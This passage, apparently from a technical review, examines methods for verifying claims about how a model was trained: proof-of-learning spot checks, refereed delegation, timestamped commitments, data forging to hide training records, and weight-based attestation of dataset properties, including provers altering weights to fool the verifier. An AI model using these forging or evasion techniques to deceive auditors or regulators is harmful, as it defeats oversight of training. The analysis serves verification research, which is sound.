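The more serious limitation is that the calculation counts only the reward and the cost of computing. In the example, a backdoor worth more than about $2,000 to the prover would make it profitable to alter one stage. Su and colleagues include such outside benefits in their condition for honesty. Ignoring false rejections, it is

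p(R + F) > c + (1 − p)V

where p is the chance of catching the cheat, R the reward, F the penalty, c the computing cost that cheating saves and V the value of the successful cheat to the prover. With 20 checks and one false stretch out of 780, the reward and penalty together must be more than 38 times V, even if cheating saves no computation at all.

The prover must also be able to pay the penalty, so Su and colleagues require a deposit before training starts. They assume that most members of the checking committee are honest and that the dataset is public. In their tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, the system caught every attack when it checked the affected stretch of training. It added 14.3% to the computation for fine-tuning a Qwen3 language model.

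### Having two trainers run the same job

Another way to find the bad step is to compare two complete runs. In *refereed delegation*, which cryptographers developed for ordinary programs, a client gives the same job to at least two trainers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee with little computing power can find the step where the runs diverged. Verde, by Arun and colleagues, adapts this method to neural networks.

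Each trainer sends the referee hashes of a few checkpoints, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The trainers then re-run the steps between the last matching checkpoint and that one, saving checkpoints more often, and send new hashes. With 20 checkpoints per round, a dispute over 78,000 steps narrows to 3,900 steps, then 195, then about 10, then one. The trainers repeat about 5% of the training in total.

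The referee doesn't have to re-run the whole disputed step. A training step consists of many *operators*, such as matrix multiplications, and the trainers also send hashes describing each operator, its inputs and its outputs. The referee finds the first operator on which they differ. If one trainer used the wrong operator or input, the referee can tell from the model's specification and the hashes. The referee has to run the operator only if the trainers agree on it and its inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

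This method catches a log with one false step as reliably as a log that is half false, which no practical number of random checks can do. The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of their wrong results, and if they all give the same wrong result, there is no dispute. The method for checking a model's answers in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on the assumption that one party is honest.

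Honest trainers must also get identical results, which is why Arun and colleagues built their reproducible operators. Using two trainers takes at least twice the computation of using one. Arun and colleagues leave open how to pay the trainers and how to find ones who won't collude or share a fault, which could happen if both rent the same data centre.

A variant that needs less computation has one party do the work and accepts the result unless somebody challenges it in time. *TAO* (2025) uses this approach for neural networks and penalises the loser of a dispute. It gives each operator its own tolerance for rounding differences, so the parties' results don't have to match exactly. *Game of Coding* (2026) objects that systems of this kind are slow, because they often leave several days for challenges. These systems also need somebody with the data, the hardware and a reason to repeat the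 work.

### When a firm makes a claim about its own model

These designs suit a client who pays others to train a model. If a firm trains a model for itself and wants to convince a regulator about it, there is no client to withhold a reward. The regulator could impose a fine instead, but the firm may gain far more from a false claim than it would save in computation. If hiding one altered stretch of training is worth $10 million to the firm, a regulator that checks 20 of 780 stretches would need a fine of more than $380 million to deter it. If the regulator re-ran half of the training, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. The firm also has to commit to its log before the regulator draws the stretches to check, and under Zhao and colleagues' scheme it needs an assigned seed before training starts.

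Refereed delegation fits this case even less well, because it needs a second trainer and there normally isn't one. Hiring one would mean paying for the training twice and handing over the data. If the firm chose the second trainer, the regulator would also have little reason to assume that at least one of the two was honest.

The method can't settle an ownership dispute either. Two rivals who claim the same model submit logs with different starting weights and batches. Because the logs describe different training runs, the first difference between them doesn't show who is lying.

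## What a valid log shows about ownership and training data

If a verifier re-runs every step in a log and gets an exact match each time, the log describes training that does lead from random starting weights to the prover's model. The prover could still be lying about ownership or training data. A thief who has only the finished model might have found a training path to it afterwards. A developer who has the complete log of the original run might have rewritten it to hide some of the data.

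### Whether the final weights give a thief a shortcut

A valid log is good evidence of ownership only if a thief can't produce one with less computation than training takes. This is the cheapness assumption, which Fang and colleagues write as

E[C(F(D, W))] ≥ E[C(P)]

W is the model's final weights, D is the dataset, and C is the resources needed to produce a log. F is any method that turns the dataset and final weights into a valid log, and P is a log from honest training that ends at the same weights.

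A method that reaches the stolen weights through genuine training steps with little compute would refute this assumption, but no known forgery does this. Proving the assumption would require ruling out every such method. That requires knowing whether anything about the training paths to a low point in a deep network's loss can be inferred from the point itself, which is still an open question in learning theory.

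Fang and colleagues proved that a forger who reliably uses much less compute than honest training would keep producing logs of a kind that is rare among honest provers. Suppose honest logs take 100 GPU-hours to produce on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a forger's logs reliably take 50. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, at most (10/50)² = 4% of honest logs take that little compute. A verifier might learn to recognise such logs. The forger couldn't save compute by repeating honest training until a run took only 50 GPU-hours, because it would take at least 27 runs to have a two-thirds chance of one.

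This safeguard would miss a forger who found a quick way to write a log of the usual length, because the definition assigns each log an amount of computation regardless of how the prover made it.

### Attempts to reach the same weights

Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that a rival is unlikely to arrive at the owner's exact model by honest training. They trained the same network several times, changing only the random starting weights and the sampling of the data. The final weights of two ResNet-20 models were about 71.5 apart on average, although each set of weights was only about 55.5 from zero. For ResNet-50, the figures were 58.1 and 44.6.

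Two sets of weights of length 55.5 would be 78.5 apart if they were at right angles. A distance of 71.5 means the angle between them is about 80 degrees, so the two models' weights have very little in common, even though the models do the same job. If two firms hold exactly the same deep network, at least one of them almost certainly copied it.

Fang and colleagues concluded that even a thief who knows the target is unlikely to steer a model towards it by reordering the training data. In the experiment described earlier, no single training image brought a separately initialised model closer to the stolen one, even after they had trained the separate model for 200 epochs on labels supplied by the stolen model. They extended this result from single images to batches because the update from a batch is the average of the updates from its images.

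This reasoning has a gap, because testing images one at a time can miss a useful batch, especially when the steps are large. Suppose the stolen model is 10 units straight ahead of the current weights. One image moves the weights 0.01 forward and 1 to the left, and another moves them 0.01 forward and 1 to the right. Either image alone leaves the weights 10.04 units from the stolen model, farther than before. Averaging the two moves in one batch cancels the sideways parts and reduces the distance to 9.99.

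Fang and colleagues' attempt with synthetic images also failed, so they believe no efficient method currently exists and expect any future one to come from advances in learning theory. They also point out that reproducing a network's exact weights would require transferring everything it has learned without loss, whereas existing transfer methods preserve only its behaviour on the task.

The assumption about how much compute forgery takes seems plausible, but the evidence for it is a few failed attempts on two image classifiers. The original claim that forging a log takes as much compute as training rested on similar evidence, and Zhang and colleagues refuted it within the year.

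### What commitments and timestamps settle

An owner can avoid relying on how much computation a log takes to produce by publishing a timestamped commitment to the log before anyone else sees the model. A thief who gets the model later can only publish later, so the earlier date identifies the owner even if the thief's log is flawless. Fang and colleagues note that this defeats both a thief who resubmits the owner's log and one who submits a different log ending at exactly the owner's weights.

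The dates show who published first, which is not always who trained the model. An employee who copies the weights before the company has published anything can publish first. If the verifier uses a fixed tolerance, the employee can forge a log with near-zero updates very quickly. A developer who never published a commitment has no early date. In these cases the verifier must again judge the logs themselves, so it matters that a log can be forged with little compute.

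The dates alone also do not settle ownership if a thief trains the stolen model a little further and logs those steps. A court first has to decide whether one model derives from the other, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

Committing to the training data forces a forger to prepare suitable data for all 780 stretches of a log, not just the 20 that a verifier asks to see, which is 39 times as much work. The commitment doesn't establish where the data came from or whether the prover had a right to use it.

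### Choosing between rival logs

When the dates don't help, a court could compare the rival logs using the method described earlier, which Chang and colleagues designed for this situation. It favours the log whose artificial images produce the most accurate new models when used as training data.

Chang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In honest training, the data determine where the weights go. A forger has to make the weights end up matching the stolen model's whatever the data are, so the forged path should reveal less about the data. They prove that it does when the forger manipulates the training algorithm and uses less computation than honest training would.

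The proof assumes that nobody can reach the stolen model with less computation than the owner used, unless the training algorithm itself uses the stolen weights. It also assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than performing the update. These assumptions are close to the claim that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training, so the theorem isn't evidence for that claim.

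In their experiments, the hardest forgery to detect was usually one made by training on real data with an extra loss term that pulled the model towards the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues' verifier would see that term in the log. Chang and colleagues let provers submit the training algorithm as a program, and assume that the verifier can't easily find out what happens inside it.

The method can badly mislead a verifier who uses too few artificial images. For the simplest network on CIFAR-10, with 100 artificial images, the new models from the honest log were 54% as accurate as those from the best forgery. With 500 images, they were 19% more accurate. A court that didn't know how many images were enough could confidently rule for the thief. The honest log's margin tended to grow with larger networks and harder datasets, which is encouraging for commercial models, although the largest network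 tested was ResNet-34.

Chang and colleagues also defeated an earlier scheme that checks six statistics of the checkpoints without using any data. Their forged log matched the honest one on five of the six. The sixth was the largest jump between neighbouring checkpoints, where a smaller value counts as evidence of an honest log. It was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one.

### Why a log doesn't identify the data

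A developer who wants to hide part of the training data already has the real checkpoints, so they don't need a shortcut to the final weights. They only have to change the record of the batches.

A training step depends on the average gradient over a batch. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient, just as different groups of people can have the same average height, so a developer can keep every checkpoint and replace only the batches that contain an incriminating record. Researchers call this *data forging*.

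The idea comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Thudi and colleagues. *Machine unlearning* means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example after a person withdraws consent. The simplest way is to retrain without the record, and a valid log that doesn't list the record looks like proof that the developer did so. Thudi and colleagues showed that the developer could write such a log without retraining. They don't regard this as an attack on proof of learning, because that scheme was meant to stop thieves who lack the original log.

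To replace a batch, their method draws many random batches from the remaining data, computes the update from each, and keeps the batch whose update lands closest to the next checkpoint. They tested it on LeNet-5 with MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replacement's update typically landed about 10⁻⁶ from the logged checkpoint. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images in total, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

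Large batches help the forger because averages over more images vary less. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single image, the chance that a batch of b images gives an update further than ε from the overall average is at most

σ²/(bε²)

Using ten times as many images per batch makes this limit ten times smaller. Thudi and colleagues used it to prove that, as batch size approaches infinity, two datasets from the same source can almost certainly stand in for each other at any tolerance above zero. Real batches are finite, so the theorem doesn't show whether forging works against a particular verifier.

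### Using a forged log to deny that a record was used

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, applied data forging to disputes over *membership inference*, a way of guessing from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone might use membership inference to accuse a developer of training on private or copyrighted material. The developer could respond with a log that omits the record but leads to almost the same model.

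Hiding one record takes a fair amount of computation. A record appears once per epoch, so in a run of 20 epochs the developer has to replace 20 batches. Trying 200 candidates for each takes 4,000 gradient computations, a third as many as the 12,000 steps in the MNIST run. Kong and colleagues reduced the computation needed to prepare such logs for a whole dataset by a factor of about a thousand, mainly by using the same replacement batches for many records.

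The researchers accepted a forged log that ended at a slightly different model from the original, as long as membership tests gave the same answers for both models. They reported that this worked for at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The replacement batches also used the images about evenly, so counting how often each image appears wouldn't expose the forgery.

These percentages measure how often membership tests agree, not whether a re-run matches within a calibrated tolerance. Agreement can also be easy to get, because a test tuned for few false positives labels few records as members and so would give the same answer for most records on almost any two models.

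The method tends to fail for unusual records, because no combination of the remaining data has the same effect on the weights. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, when the record has a feature that no other record shares. An accuser who knows the exact size of the original dataset can also notice that a record is missing.

Kong and colleagues argue that the forged log only has to create reasonable doubt, so it doesn't matter whether the developer actually trained that way. This defence may work when the accuser has to prove that the record was used. It doesn't help a developer who has to convince a regulator that the record was not used, because a regulator who knows about data forging has no reason to accept the log as proof.

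### Whether a verifier can detect forged batches

Thudi and colleagues didn't say what error a verifier should tolerate. Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small depends on how large the errors in honest logs are. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small networks on images, text and tabular data, re-ran each step ten times and recorded the largest error. They then ran the published forging methods on the same logs.

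The errors below are distances after a single step, not divided by the distance between independent models. *Bfloat16* is a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer significant digits than *float16*.

| Number format | Largest honest errors, by network | Forging errors when the whole batch is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times as large |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times as large |
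| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times as large |

A verifier who knows the honest error can easily detect a batch that the forger has replaced completely. A batch with only one record replaced is harder to detect. In 32-bit training, replacing one record produced an error between about 10 and nearly 100,000 times the honest error. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. The bfloat16 result is the most worrying because developers of large models commonly train in that format.

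The error depends largely on how well the model has already learned the record. If its loss on the record is low, the record contributes little to the gradient and the forger can easily find a substitute. Early in training, the loss is usually high, which makes the forgery easier to detect. Since the record appears in every epoch, the forger has to replace it in these early steps too.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect existing forgery methods if it re-runs the forged steps, but nothing in the log indicates which steps those are. If a record was in 20 of 12,000 batches and the verifier re-runs a random 1% of the steps, it has about an 18% chance of re-running at least one of the 20. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that proving what data a model was trained on requires re-running every step.

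The verifier also needs to know how much error to expect from honest training on the prover's hardware. For LeNet on MNIST, re-running 32-bit training on the same GPU gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while re-running it on another type gave about 10⁻⁷. With deterministic settings, the error was zero on the same GPU but 10⁻⁶ on the other type. Under those settings, an error of 10⁻⁶, as in the 2021 experiments, would therefore be obvious on the same GPU but look like ordinary hardware noise on the other type.

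In 2023, Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier should accept no error at all. According to Suliman and colleagues, their reasoning was that training with the original seed, software and hardware is deterministic, so any difference suggests cheating. Baluta and colleagues also proved that the methods existing at the time could not exactly forge the logs in earlier studies. Suliman and colleagues object that a verifier often doesn't have the original hardware. This objection is weaker for models trained with newer software that gives identical results on different machines, but it still applies to most existing models.

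### Batches that match exactly

Existing methods search real training examples for replacements. A forger could instead construct new examples, and Suliman and colleagues asked whether these could produce exactly the same gradient as the original batch.

For an ordinary fully connected network and a batch of one example, they proved that this is impossible. With larger batches it can be possible. Let d be the number of input values per example, b the number of examples in the batch and h the number of units in the network's first hidden layer. There are infinitely many other batches with the same gradient whenever

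d × b > h × (d + b)

The left side is the number of values the forger can change, and the right side is the number of conditions those changes have to meet. With 8 hidden units and a batch of 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so the forger has far more values to change than conditions to meet. With 100 hidden units, the batch would need at least 115 images for the left side to be larger. If the first layer has as many units as the input has values, no batch is large enough for the theorem to apply.

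Suliman and colleagues constructed such batches with errors of around 10⁻⁷, which is within the range of errors from honest 32-bit computation. But the changed pixels may not be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as they must be in a real image, so a simple check of the pixel values could expose the forgery. Finding an exact match among valid images may be computationally infeasible, though this is a conjecture.

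The dispute is only partly settled. The published forging methods usually leave errors that a careful verifier can measure, but nobody has shown that better methods are impossible, and the experiments used networks with fewer than six million weights. Data without a fixed set of allowed values, such as sensor readings, might also be easier to forge than images.

### Checking the data against the checkpoints

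Data forging depends on the developer's freedom to choose what goes into each batch. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed removing this freedom by having the developer commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier can then work out which examples belong in each batch and reject a log that lists different ones.

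This works best if the seed depends on a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Removing one record then changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the other records. The old checkpoints no longer fit the new order, so the developer would have to train again. A fixed order also stops a developer from choosing batches in advance that imitate a forbidden record and releasing the resulting model. Exact re-running wouldn't expose this, because the developer did train on the batches in the log.

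Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also proposed a test based on *memorisation*. Just after a model trains on an example, its loss on that example is usually a little lower than on similar examples it hasn't seen, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier measures how much the model's loss fell between two checkpoints, both on examples the log lists for that interval and on comparable examples that were not in the training data. If the loss fell by 0.10 on the listed examples and by 0.02 on the others, the model probably trained on the listed ones in that interval. If it fell by 0.02 on both, the log is suspect.

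The test needs only forward passes, so measuring 1% of the examples at two checkpoints each would take less than 1% of the computation used for training. It can expose a developer who lists data that wasn't used in training, for instance to hide the real training data. It can also expose invented checkpoints, because a model shouldn't have memorized data it never trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested their checks on language models and reported that the checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time.

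The memorisation test is much weaker at detecting data that the developer used but left out of the log, because the verifier can measure the loss only on examples it already has. Given a suspect document, the verifier can check whether the loss on it dropped suddenly between two checkpoints, which is more informative than testing the finished model alone. But the loss on a single document also varies for other reasons, and the model may have seen a near-copy elsewhere. A few undeclared examples that plant a backdoor could go undetected by both this test and a re-run with a loose tolerance.

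Later systems narrow this gap by recording each update more exactly. Because Open-1B has a fixed data order and exactly reproducible steps, an undeclared example would show up in any step that someone re-runs. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* re-runs only some updates, so finding a single false one still depends on chance.

All these checks require the verifier to see checkpoints and at least some of the training data, which the developer may be unable or unwilling to share.

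## Judging the training data from a model's weights: error rates with honest provers

In ML-based attestation, the verifier runs a classifier that takes only the finished model as input, so the verifier needs neither checkpoints nor the prover's data. Duddu and colleagues adapted the method from *property inference*, a privacy attack that estimates a statistic of the training data, such as the share of women.

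Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define the attack as a guessing game. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its own emails, and an outsider wants to know whether 50% or 80% of them were negative in tone, which may reveal how business is going. In the game, a trainer picks one of the two shares at random, trains a filter on emails with that share and gives the filter to the outsider, who examines it and guesses the share. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the filter leaks something about the emails if the outsider can do better than that.

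A verifier has a harder task than this outsider because the verifier has to tell the required share apart from every other share the data might have, rather than choose between two.

### How the verifier trains its classifier

Suppose a regulator requires that half of the people in a dataset be women. The verifier draws many datasets from its own data on the same population, with the share of women ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. It then trains a *shadow model* on each one, which *Distribution inference risks* (2022) defines as a model with the same architecture and training settings as the model under examination. Because the verifier knows the share of women in each shadow model's training data, it can use the shadow models' weights as labelled examples to train an *attestation classifier*. This classifier takes the weights of the prover's model as input and outputs a score, and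 the verifier accepts the prover's claim if the score is above a threshold.

Duddu and colleagues use only the weights of the model's first layer, because Suri and Evans found that this layer reveals more about the data than later layers do. The best layer may depend on which property of the data is being inferred, though. On photographs of celebrities, Suri and Evans learned more about the share of women from the early, convolutional layers and more about the share of old people from the later ones.

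The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. One of the models in these experiments has 32 neurons in its first layer, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to rearrange them without changing what the model does. The attestation classifier therefore processes each neuron's weights in the same way and adds up the results, so the order doesn't affect its output.

The verifier needs full access to the weights, the architecture and training settings to build realistic shadow models, a list of the shares the data might have, and data from the same distribution as the prover's. That data may be the hardest to get. A regulator can easily obtain census records, but perhaps not thousands of X-rays from hospitals like the prover's.

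Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models on one A100 GPU in 50 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the task. Training ten attestation classifiers took another 6 to 200 minutes. The verifier can reuse a classifier for every prover with the same task and requirement, so the computation is modest for small models. But each shadow model takes roughly as much computation as the prover's own training. If the prover's model cost $1 million to train, 1,000 shadow models would cost about $1 billion.

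### Results on four tasks

Duddu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. One model judged from an X-ray of a hand whether the patient was above a certain age, and the property was the share of women among the patients. Another sorted computer science papers by subject using a graph of their citations, and the property was the average number of links per paper. The third predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and two properties were tested separately, the share of women and the share of white people. Some provers made false claims, but none had altered a model to make it pass.

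The classifier often failed to recognise an exact value. For 50% women in the census data, its *AUC* (the chance that it scores a true claim higher than a false one) was 0.55, and guessing would get 0.5. Duddu and colleagues therefore widened most of the targets to include the neighbouring values. A claim of 50% women then counted as true if the real share was 40%, 50% or 60%.

Widening the target helped a lot on the X-rays, where the AUC for 60% women rose from 0.68 to 0.87. On the census data, the AUC for 50% women rose only to 0.65, and for 60% women it fell from 0.75 to 0.63. At 0% and 100%, the classifier was already perfect and widening made it worse, so Duddu and colleagues kept those targets exact.

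The table shows how many true claims the verifier accepted when it set the threshold for a false acceptance rate of 5%. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

| Task and property | Most true claims accepted | Fewest true claims accepted | Highest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, share of women | 99% (target 30%) | 39% (target 60%) | 25% |
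| Citations, links per paper | 100% (targets 9, 10, 16 and 17) | 24% (target 11) | 19% |
| Census, share of women | 100% (targets 0% and 100%) | 12% (targets 40% and 70%) | 41% |
| Census, share of white people | 100% (targets 0% and 100%) | 5% (target 70%) | 42% |

A verifier who ignored the model and accepted 5% of claims at random would also accept 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. At this threshold, the classifier did no better than random acceptance for a target of 70% white people.

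Testing the classifier at a single threshold can understate its accuracy. For a target of 11 links per paper, the verifier accepted only 24% of true claims when it tolerated a false acceptance rate of 5%. It could have accepted 84% by tolerating a rate of 16%, which was the equal error rate. No threshold works well in the middle of the census range, where the equal error rate was about 40%.

For a target of 50% women in the census data, the verifier accepted 13% of true claims. If 100 provers make this claim and half are telling the truth, the verifier accepts on average 6.5 of the 50 true claims and 2.5 of the 50 false ones, so more than a quarter of the claims it accepts are false. It also rejects the claims of about 43 truthful provers, who would need another way to prove them, such as the cryptographic check that Duddu and colleagues offer as a fallback.

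Other thresholds give different numbers but no good option:

| Threshold set for | True claims accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 50) | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false acceptances | 6.5 | 2.5 | 28% |
| Equal error rates (41%) | 29.5 | 20.5 | 41% |
| 5% false rejections | 47.5 | 38.5 | 45% |

With the most lenient threshold, the test rejects only 23% of the false claims. This is barely better than accepting every claim, which would make half of the accepted claims false. If the false claims were spread evenly over the eight shares outside the target, a quarter of them came from datasets with no women or no men, so the classifier may have detected little more than those.

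An acceptance also means less with the wider targets. A firm whose data included 40% women could claim 50%, and its claim would count as true in the experiment.

### Why middle proportions are harder

The classifier's perfect scores on the census data were for datasets that contained only women, no women, only white people or no white people. Suri and Evans likewise found that detecting whether a group is present is much easier than estimating its share. They think this is because sex and race are inputs to the census model, so the absence of a group directly affects the weights.

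The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose the records code women as 1 and men as 0. If the data contains no women, this input is always 0, so the gradients for the weights that multiply it are also 0, and training never moves those weights from their random starting values. Even a few women in the data would move them. Going from 40% to 50% women changes the average gradient only slightly, and differences in random starting weights and batches can easily hide that change.

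The extremes may be harder to recognise when the property is not an input. Suri and Evans could not reliably identify models trained on sets of the celebrity photographs that included no men or no women.

Another reason is that a middle share would be harder to estimate precisely even from the records themselves. Estimating a share α from n random records gives an average squared error of α(1 − α)/n. This is largest at 50%, where α(1 − α) is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at 10% and 0 at 0%. An estimate of a middle share can also be too high or too low, but if the true share is 0% or 100%, the estimate can err in only one direction.

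Suri and Evans use the same formula to express how much a model reveals. They trained classifiers to estimate the share directly, measured the average squared error ω, and calculated how many random records would give an equally good estimate:

n = α(1 − α)/ω

For women in the census data, ω was 0.053, a typical error of 23 percentage points. Averaged over the different shares, reading the model's weights was about as informative as seeing 9 random records. For women in the X-ray data, ω was 0.001, a typical error of about 3 points, and reading the weights was about as informative as seeing 269 random records.

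Nobody has a good explanation for this difference between datasets. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) used the celebrity photographs to test whether a model reveals more about properties closely related to its task, and found no clear trend. A verifier therefore can't predict how well the method will work on a new task without training shadow models and measuring the error rates.

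Those measurements may be too optimistic. An earlier team reported 97% accuracy in telling models trained on census data that was 38% women from models trained on data that was 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced the result, but accuracy fell to 62% when they kept the attacker's data separate from the trainer's and gave the datasets the same size and income mix. The original classifier had apparently relied on differences other than the share of women. Real provers' datasets will also differ in size, source and cleaning, and these differences could cause a classifier trained on the verifier's own data to misjudge the share of women.

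### Better classifiers and larger models

Reading the weights may not be the best way to judge a model's training data. Suri and colleagues compared a model's outputs with those of shadow models on the same inputs and checked which group of shadow models it resembled more. This method did better on average than reading the weights in 9 of 12 comparisons. For models that detect smiles, accuracy at distinguishing training data with 50% women from data with other shares rose from 68% to 85%. On newer census data, accuracy rose only from 81% to 82.5%.

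The output-based method also improved with more shadow models. On the census data, it was right 73% of the time with 5 shadow models for each share and 90% with 400. These accuracies are for choosing between two known shares, so a verifier who has to rule out every other share would probably be less accurate. Duddu and colleagues used the weight-reading classifier, so their error rates don't show how well an output-based verifier would do.

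Models with more capacity to learn complex patterns seem to reveal less about their training data. Suri and colleagues distinguished the shares 87% of the time for simple models, such as random forests, and 73% for small neural networks. All these models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about modern systems.

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) designed a classifier that accounts for the many ways to rearrange a language model's weights without changing its behaviour. It predicted the mixture of texts in the training data with 25% less error than earlier classifiers of the same type, but they tested it only on very small language models.

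*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of data used for fine-tuning by comparing a model with the public model it started from. The method creates 15 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights. At each one, it measures how strongly examples from each category would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and a small neural network turns these measurements into estimated shares. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older language models, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. The verifier needs the original model and samples from the source of the fine-tuning data.

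A verifier can also look for clues outside the weights. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) uses a model's published list of tokens to estimate how common each token was in the hidden text. It then divides each token's share among languages or subjects according to how common the token is in known texts of each kind. If a token makes up 2% of the hidden text and is three times as common in the English sample as in the French one, it adds 1.5 percentage points to English and 0.5 to French. But a developer may have built the vocabulary from different text than it used to train the model.

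The most accurate estimates come from text that a language model generates. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors. Women made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. The researchers prompted each model to write thousands of new conversations and counted the female patients in them. When the models had learned to produce both sides of the conversation, the average error for Llama-3 was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, and it was no larger at 50% than at 30% or 70%.

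The same method failed when Llama-1 had learned to produce only the doctor's answers. Its errors were 36.5 points at 30% women, 15.5 at 50% and 1.5 at 70%, as if it estimated roughly two-thirds women whatever the true share. That is close to the 64% that Llama-1 produced before fine-tuning. A second method used 35 to 42 shadow models and compared how often particular words appeared in the outputs. It did better at 30% and 50% women, with errors of about 11 and 7 points, but worse at 70%, where its error was also about 7. In a separate test, building the shadow models from Llama-3 instead of Llama-1 raised the errors at 30% and 70% women from about 7 points to about 20.

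These results show that middle proportions aren't always hard to recognise and that a verifier doesn't always need 1,000 shadow models. However, they concern fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can shift the share that a model's outputs suggest without any change to that dataset. The results also cover too few models to establish error rates for attestation. For each base model, the test with women included nine fine-tuned models, and a claim of 50% would be false for six of them. Even if a verifier correctly rejected all six, its false acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 39%, since a verifier with that rate would still reject all six about 5% of the time.

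## Manipulated models, and whether hardening the verifier makes it less accurate

The classifier's error rates on census records, X-rays and citations are for models that provers did not change after training. But a prover can change the weights before the verifier sees them, and Duddu and colleagues also tested models changed in this way.

### Why small changes to the weights can fool a classifier

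An attestation classifier turns a long list of weights into a score, much as an image classifier does with a long list of pixels. If an attacker knows how the score responds to each number, they can nudge every number in the direction that raises it. Each nudge is tiny, but the effects add up. For a classifier that simply multiplies each weight by a coefficient c and adds the results, changing all n weights by ε raises the score by

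ε × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of a model's 1,000 weights, with coefficients of size 0.1. Changing each weight by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.1. A classifier can therefore tolerate the random differences between honest models and still fail against deliberate changes. Real attestation classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave roughly like one for small changes to the weights.

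An attacker who alters a photograph of a cat has to keep the changes small, because large ones would be visible or would turn the photograph into something else. A prover can change a model's weights by any amount, as long as the model still works. Those changes don't affect what data the model was trained on, so a false claim about that data stays false.

Some changes don't affect the model's behaviour at all. Many networks use *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In these networks, a prover can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, and every output stays the same. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier proposal to use this kind of rescaling to protect models against property inference. A verifier could probably undo the rescaling by scaling every neuron to a standard size before reading the weights.

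### What the manipulations achieved

The dishonest provers in Duddu and colleagues' experiments did not have the verifier's classifier, so they trained a substitute on their own data, found changes that fooled it, and relied on the same changes fooling the original. As a worst case, the substitute had the same architecture as the verifier's classifier. The researchers found the changes with Autoattack, a standard set of attacks from research on image classifiers.

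They allowed each first-layer weight to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, so a weight of 0.200 could end up between 0.169 and 0.231. The limit comes from image research, where it means 8 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. It has no natural meaning for weights, and a real prover could make larger changes.

Changing the first layer can make the model less accurate, because the later layers learned to work with the original one. The prover can repair this by keeping the altered first layer fixed and training the later layers a little more. The verifier reads only the first layer, so this extra training doesn't undo the manipulation.

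The repair usually worked. The citation models classified 72% of papers correctly before and 70% to 72% afterwards. The census models were as accurate as before or up to 3 percentage points better, probably because of the extra training. The X-ray models did worst when the target was 50% women, with accuracy falling from 78% to 70%, but for most other targets they lost no more than 2 points.

The verifier accepted every manipulated model for all nine citation targets and for most of the X-ray targets. One exception was the X-ray target of 80% women, where it accepted only 4%. Acceptance rates on the census data varied widely. For targets of 0% and 100%, where the classifier had been perfect with honest provers, the verifier accepted at most 2% of the manipulated models. A group's complete absence from the data probably leaves too strong a trace for changes of this size to hide.

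### Training the classifier on manipulated models

The usual way to harden a classifier is *adversarial training*. The verifier manipulates some of its own shadow models, labels them with the true makeup of their training data, and adds them to the classifier's training examples. The classifier then has to rely on signs of the data that remain after the manipulation.

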